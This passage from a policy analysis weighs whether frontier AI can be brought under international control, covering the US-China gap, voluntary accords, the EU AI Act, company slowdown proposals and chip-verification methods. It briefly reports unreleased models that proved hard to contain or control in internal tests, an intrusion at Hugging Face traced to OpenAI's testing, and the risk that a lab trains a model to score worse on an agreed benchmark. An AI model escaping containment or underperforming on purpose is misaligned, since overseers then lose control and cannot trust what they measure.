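Other figures make the lead look almost negligible. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7 per cent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3 per cent. But a percentage gap in scores is hard to interpret. If one model answers 970 of 1,000 questions correctly and another answers 944, the second scores only 2.7 per cent lower but makes nearly twice as many mistakes.

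Assessments of Moonshot's Kimi K3 differed widely. When it came out in July 2026, Axios announced that China had erased the American lead. A week later, the British and American institutes published a joint test of its hacking skills (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so on 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Still, it finished the attack once in ten tries, which no open-weight model is known to have done in the institutes' earlier tests.

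By late November, Ahmed (2026) had suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) might widen the gap, leaving Chinese models up to nine months behind.

### The models that the public cannot use

All of these measures compare models that outsiders can test, so they miss the strongest models, which are unreleased. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release them. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Chinese companies seem to hold back less. If so, the American lead is longer than measured, but nobody outside the companies knows by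 how much.

Companies announce some models publicly but restrict who can use them. Anthropic's November announcement describes two versions of one model. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon in October to selected users only. Government testers get more access than customers do. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the institutes ran the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do.

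The American government may have wider access than this, on terms that were still unpublished in September. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems. On 9 September a coalition organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked President Trump to publish the framework, objecting to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access.

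### What governments have on paper

The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of the computing that AI companies rent, did not sign, and neither did any foreign company or government. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the signing, the vice president praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

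The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and each company chooses and pays its own. None of the commitments limits how capable a model may be.

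The Washington summit of late September produced even less that anyone could enforce. President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) describes this as the start of a bilateral dialogue that left the technology rivalry unresolved. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). These accounts are compatible if the channel is only a place to talk. The two governments did agree to discuss a way of notifying each other of AI incidents. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, and Trump said he would leave regulation as it was.

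The European Union's AI Act is a law that bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. The makers of the largest models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. An amendment that took effect in July postponed separate duties for AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

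The act presumes that a model is among the largest if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch's estimates, several of them speculative, put xAI's Grok 4 at about 50 times that threshold and GPT-5 at nearly seven times, but DeepSeek-V3 at about a third of it and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at about two-fifths. The threshold therefore covers mostly American companies and misses several of the strongest Chinese models of 2025, although the Commission can add a model that falls below it. The duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, so they largely do not cover a model that stays inside an American laboratory.

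In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance for talks between governments. Neither body can make rules. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. The same month, its delegation to a summit in India rejected global governance of AI (White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

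The G20, which includes both the United States and China, has produced one AI compact, and Britain plans to seek another. G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), from a meeting in North Carolina on 2 September, presents AI as a source of productivity and industrial growth. On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and his office said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. As of early December there was no text to sign.

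### What the leading companies have offered

The first offer came from Anthropic, which had the top-ranked public model. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which asks AI companies to slow how fast their models improve so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei did not ask for a halt and expected progress still to seem fast. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Within two days, the heads of other large AI companies had joined the call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

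On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

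An agreed limit needs a scale, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model goes through a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word). If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the words that really came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four words. Better models have lower perplexity, so under a limit nobody could go below a set perplexity without showing safeguards.

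Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections. First, perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Second, it is easy to game, presumably because a company could train a model to do worse on the agreed text and no worse at anything else. Third, a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting rewards for success. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software while barely changing its perplexity, so the limit would do little to restrict it.

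The disagreement is over which measure to use. Neither company has published a binding commitment, and no Chinese company has agreed to either proposal.

### Whose lead the proposals would protect

Sceptics suspect that leading companies favour rules that keep them ahead. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules to suit itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect similar behaviour from any firm that is confident of winning. Compliance also costs small companies proportionately more. If audits and controls cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, they would take about a fifth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million, but a thousandth of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in revenue.

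The usual reply is that a company that slows down gives its rivals a chance to catch up, but that depends on whether the rivals slow down too. For example, if American companies had a seven-month lead and worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies did not slow down, the Americans would make six months of progress, measured at the present speed, and the Chinese would make twelve. The lead would shrink to one month.

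If both sides go at half speed, the Chinese companies are still seven months' worth of progress behind, but they now need 14 months to make that much progress. In this version the sceptics are right, and Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse this kind of deal. Under a fixed limit for everyone, the leader would instead lose its lead. Altman and Brockman's limits would move, so the result would depend on who could show adequate safeguards first, which might well be the companies with the most money and the largest safety teams.

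tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) raise a third possibility in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. They ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, since some Chinese capability is homegrown and some comes from American technology through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The House committee also concluded that much of the apparent Chinese progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, though it has reason to stress this because its report argues for tougher measures against China.

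If half of Chinese progress depends on American models and slows when they do, Chinese companies would advance nine months' worth instead of twelve in a year when only American companies deliberately go at half speed. The American lead would shrink from seven months to four. If the United States also managed to block all copying, Chinese companies would advance six months' worth and the lead would stay at seven. American companies could then slow down together, without a treaty, and without losing any of their lead over China. That would make an early slowdown easier, but it would also remove one of the United States' reasons to negotiate. The whole calculation depends on the real share of Chinese progress that relies on American models, which is unknown.

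### Regimes, promises and proposals

A control regime needs agreed limits on a technology and some body or procedure behind them.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What checks there are | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six American companies, voluntarily | Auditors whom the companies hire | A promise |
| US-China channel on AI safety | Nobody | None | An agreement to talk |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer AI in 27 countries | European Commission and national authorities, with fines | A control regime, mostly without the holders' governments |
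| Restrictions on chips and chip-making machines | Mainly buyers in China | Export licensing in each country | Parallel national laws |
| UN panel and dialogue | Nobody | None | Forums |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Independent checks, if governments agree to them | A proposal |
| Slowdown and agreed limits | Nobody yet | None yet | Proposals by companies |

Of these, only the EU AI Act fits the definition, and neither the United States nor China is a party to it. The chip restrictions have more effect on who can build frontier AI, but they limit other countries and not American companies. The United States and China have not agreed on any rule that limits what either may build.

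## Which conditions carry over to frontier AI

The earlier cases suggest six conditions that made holders more willing to accept limits on themselves, or made the limits easier to keep. A missing condition makes a deal on frontier AI less likely but does not rule it out, since few of the earlier agreements met all six.

### The leader expects to lose its lead soon

In 1945 Vannevar Bush and James Conant thought the Soviet Union would build a bomb within about four years, and they wanted to bargain. General Groves expected it to take 20 years and saw no need to hurry.

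On past trends, the leading American AI companies are in the position Bush and Conant described, because the best Chinese models have usually been only months behind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

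The best argument against relying on past trends is that AI may soon do most of the research that improves AI. Suppose the American lead is seven months, and automation makes American research five times as fast while Chinese research continues at its present speed. After half a year, the Americans have made 30 months' worth of progress, measured at the present speed, and the Chinese six, so the lead has grown to 31 months' worth. If Chinese companies automate too, seven months after the Americans, the gap stops growing at 35 months' worth. The Chinese would still be only seven months behind at the new speed, but the American systems would be much further ahead of theirs than they are now.

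An American official who thinks this fairly likely has a reason to wait, as did the sole holder in the earlier example who saw a 30 per cent chance of a lasting lead. Scher and colleagues see a reason to hurry, because they expect chips to spread and an agreement to become harder to check.

### A rival is close behind

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own long-range missiles in 1972, when they were near parity and each could destroy the other. China meets the looser version of this condition, because it also has the technology and its models are not far behind American ones. It is much further behind in computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI attribute about 1.1 million of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips to Chinese owners, or about one in 18.

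*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, argues that the two countries are vulnerable to each other anyway, because either government could slow the other's AI work by sabotaging chip suppliers, corrupting training data or attacking data centres with malware. It also argues that a country racing ahead could not keep its methods secret, so its rival would soon catch up on algorithms.

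This is the strongest argument that AI already has something like nuclear deterrence, but nobody has tested it. A cyberattack might set the leading country back a few months, which is a much weaker threat than the loss of its cities. A government that believed it was close to a decisive lead might accept the delay.

### The holder has little use for what it gives up

The superpowers agreed not to put military bases in Antarctica or nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had started to build either. Frontier AI is different because companies already make money from it, and armies and governments already use it.

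The security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make a related objection in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that the value of nuclear weapons depends on whether a country has them at all, since even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat it. The value of AI, like that of engines and electricity, increases gradually as the technology performs better. AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. So they would rather adapt existing bodies, such as the one that sets standards for civil aviation, than build a new agency on the nuclear model.

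If they are right, there is no natural place to set a limit on AI, and the holder gives something up wherever governments set it. But the limit is also easier to keep, because when value rises by degrees, a small secret breach brings only a small gain. Fairly crude monitoring may then be enough, just as a few hidden bombs matter little among thousands. Cheating becomes much more dangerous if there is a threshold beyond which one side wins for good. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might create such a threshold, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. They wrote in June 2025, over a year before the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown.

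One reply is that an agreement could cover only the most dangerous training or uses. The 2026 essay in AI Frontiers suggests stopping AI systems from conducting AI research on their own, or limiting how long they may work unsupervised, while training for safety and medicine continues. An even narrower limit already exists as a political statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November that AI should not launch major strikes on its own, though neither side explained how this would work. Neither government is known to want such a system, so the pledge resembles the ban on orbital bombs.

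Limits that would slow AI in general require much greater sacrifices. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By their figures, DeepSeek's R1 used about four times that amount and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 500 times the limit. Companies could keep selling their existing models, but they could not train successors at anything near the present scale. Even the ban on automated research would affect plans that companies have begun to carry out, and they would have to give up more as those plans advance.

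### Others can withhold something the holder needs

American satellites were useless in 1964 without other countries' telephone networks. Europe got binding rules on American access to SWIFT's records once it could withhold those records. American AI companies similarly depend on chips from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands.

However, the governments that could withhold these things are cooperating with Washington. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that nine governments, including the United States, agreed in November to identify and protect AI technologies and supply chains exposed to risks involving China. These allies also rely on American protection, as Belfield noted.

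The United States has more to withhold from China, but it has not offered to trade it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent kept chip export controls out of the talks when he proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two presidents then agreed on a dialogue, and its next exchange was due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

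The condition therefore barely holds for the country in the lead. The strongest evidence against this is that China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, weapons and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on them, then suspended the controls for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. This shows that China can withhold something American industry needs, although the bargain was about trade and did not limit AI.

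Horowitz and Kahn expect the American hold over chips to weaken too, because smugglers evade export controls and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to make substitutes. An offer to relax the controls would therefore probably win fewer concessions in five years than it would now.

Countries without frontier AI need a different reason to join. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that the IAEA and the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons both help their members with peaceful uses, and suggests that an AI agreement could do the same.

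### Others can see a breach

Between the world wars, spies could see a battleship in its dockyard, and from 1972 satellites could count missile launchers. Inspectors have less to see with AI, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, warns that people who borrow nuclear methods for AI often confuse two kinds of checking. The IAEA checks civilian programmes inside a country, whereas arms control treaties let rivals check each other's weapons. An agreement between the United States and China would need the second kind, and each government would also have to check its own companies. Most proposals for a limit on training follow roughly these steps:

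1. Governments agree on a limit, usually a number of arithmetic operations for one training run.
2. They find the chips that already exist. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading chips to an owner, and has located sites that hold about 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that more work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.
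3. They follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre, which is feasible because so few companies make the best chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check later that the chip has not moved. A trusted server sends it a signal and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fibre, so a reply to Singapore within ten milliseconds cannot have come from Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometres away.
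4. They look for undeclared sites. A site with 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit) draws about ten megawatts and has large cooling equipment, which satellites can pick out.
5. They check what the declared chips are doing. Inspectors can use cameras, power meters and taps on the network, and can rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match.

How much this catches depends on the limit. Here is how long sites of different sizes would take to reach three limits that researchers have proposed, assuming each H100 does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its rated speed.

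| Limit on one training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 23 days | 2 days | 6 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 8 months | 23 days | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 63 years | 6 years | 8 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 chips. A program that recognised every data centre above ten megawatts in satellite images missed all four smaller ones in its sample. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. A site too small to spot could therefore break a strict limit of 10²⁴ in about three weeks. A limit of 10²⁷ is much easier to police, but it is twice what Grok 4 used, so it would hardly have constrained anyone in 2025.

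Several things would escape these checks:

- **Sites that someone hides on purpose.** Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide.
- **Better algorithms.** Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After three years, governments would have to cut a limit of 10²⁵ to about 4 × 10²³ to hold models to the same ability, and 370 chips could break the new limit as quickly as 10,000 could break the old one.
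- **Stolen or open weights.** A limit on training does nothing about models that already exist, and anyone who has the weights can improve a model with far less computation than it took to train.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that a panel of experts regularly lower the limit. Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research itself, which is much harder to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models with fewer than eight H100s each. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers who want to push the frontier still need larger, more visible experiments. Scher lists 28 ways to check on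 research, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews and surprise searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice with no right of refusal, but no member has ever asked for one.

The newest work agrees that people can already do much of the checking, but that most of the technical tools are unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as ready to use but too labour-intensive for constant monitoring. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot for proving narrow claims, such as that certain chips are only running a model and not training one. Amodo builds such equipment, so it has an interest in the idea. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who does not claim to be an expert, concludes that a pause today would probably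 mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) sorts the methods into oversight by people, technical proof and checks built into infrastructure, and reports that they vary in maturity.

The main argument that governments need not wait for better tools comes from the August essay in AI Frontiers. Under its proposal, the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies, with access to buildings, staff messages, code and records of computer use. They could enforce narrow limits that satellites could not check, such as a ban on AI systems doing research on their own.

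Coe and Vaynman think rivals usually refuse this kind of inspection because the inspectors would learn how to build what they were inspecting. The essay answers that states can already steal most of these secrets. That is probably too optimistic, because Chinese companies would have less need to train their models on American models' answers if they could read everything in American laboratories.

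Panda and McKeon expect the main obstacle to be political, as it was for nuclear weapons. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also think outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, also identifies workable approaches to verification, but expects severe political difficulty over AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The Shenzhen pledge falls in that area, so the limit that requires the least sacrifice from the two governments may also be one of the hardest to verify.

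### The holder is a state, or answers to one

In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the factories, so no company had to consent to international control. Today private companies own the strongest AI models, and a treaty binds only states. To control the models by treaty, the American government would have to sign it, get the Senate's approval, pass a law binding the companies, and let foreign inspectors into private offices. The process can stall at the Senate, which has never approved the Law of the Sea Convention.

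The nearest precedents, Comsat, ICANN and SWIFT, are also private bodies. In each case a government with authority over the organization got what it wanted, at least until SWIFT moved its European records out of American reach. An AI company might similarly move its work to a country outside the agreement, which is one reason to track chips.

None of those three had a serious domestic competitor, whereas several American companies are racing each other. Fortune (2026) cites experts who say no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. The companies want government-backed checks that hold all of them to the same rules at the same time. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

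Governments also depend on what companies notice and report. Fortune reported that, before that request, an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had come from OpenAI's internal testing. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and told the police days before OpenAI linked it to its testing.

AI companies answer to governments, but no American or Chinese law limits how capable a model they may build. The best argument that private ownership is no obstacle to international control is that it makes enforcement easier. No court could have forced the American government to give up its bombs in 1946, but a court can fine an AI company or shut it down. That advantage would disappear if a government took over the strongest models for its own use.

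### How two draft agreements use the precedents

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Their draft has a preamble modelled on that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they cite the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning a technology before anyone has it. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²², and forbid keeping more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. On the assumptions used above, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Only members could own chips that might lead to superintelligence.

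The draft would bind the United States and China along with everyone else, unlike the 1968 treaty, which let existing holders keep weapons that others may not have. Its authors acknowledge that this gives up the American lead. But those two countries would be the only initial members of the council that governs the agreement, so the holders would still run it.

The paper says earlier agreements show that governments can set up such mechanisms, "not that it will be effective" to do so for AI. It also says that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt, and proposes starting with confidence-building and transparency. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a milder proposal from July, a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

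Finke's July 2026 paper, which assumes a similar limit on training, is about how an agreement should end. Finke examined the exit terms of eight treaties, including the 1922 limits on warships, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 treaty on missile defence. None specifies what would show that its purpose had been achieved. Most only let a member leave, usually after some months' notice.

Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to relax the limits. Finke bases this on the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to do research before they agreed on any limits. Finke would have the limits in force from the start, however, because AI advances much faster than ozone loss. A member could leave on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which any company has built a large data centre.

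Finke chose that period to cover an outsider that starts building, but it offers less protection against a member that already has the chips. According to the table of training times, a government that expelled the inspectors and used 100,000 chips for training would pass a limit of 10²⁵ in about two days. The consultants who wrote the American atomic plan in 1946 expected about a year of warning. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips, which might give the world a decade or more, but left them in place to keep the agreement politically possible.

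### The six conditions now

| Condition | Case it comes from | Does it hold for frontier AI? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader expects to lose its lead soon | Bush's and Groves's forecasts, 1944–46 | Yes on past trends | Signs that automated research is lengthening the lead |
| A rival is close behind | American-Soviet missile limits, 1972 | Yes for public models, no for computing power | China makes its own leading chips, or loses access to foreign ones |
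| The holder has little use for what it gives up | Antarctica and orbital weapons | No for a general limit on training, yes for a few narrow bans | A serious accident, or a ban agreed before the use becomes valuable |
| Others can withhold something the holder needs | Intelsat, and SWIFT's records | Barely for the United States, more so for China | Allies use their hold on chips, or China ties minerals to AI |
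| Others can see a breach | Warships between the wars, and missile launchers | Yes for most large sites, no for small ones, algorithms or copied weights | Working monitoring equipment would help, and more efficient training would hurt |
| The holder is a state, or answers to one | Comsat, ICANN and SWIFT, in contrast to the 1946 plans | Partly, since governments could bind the companies but have not limited what they build | A law that limits training, or a government takeover of the strongest models |
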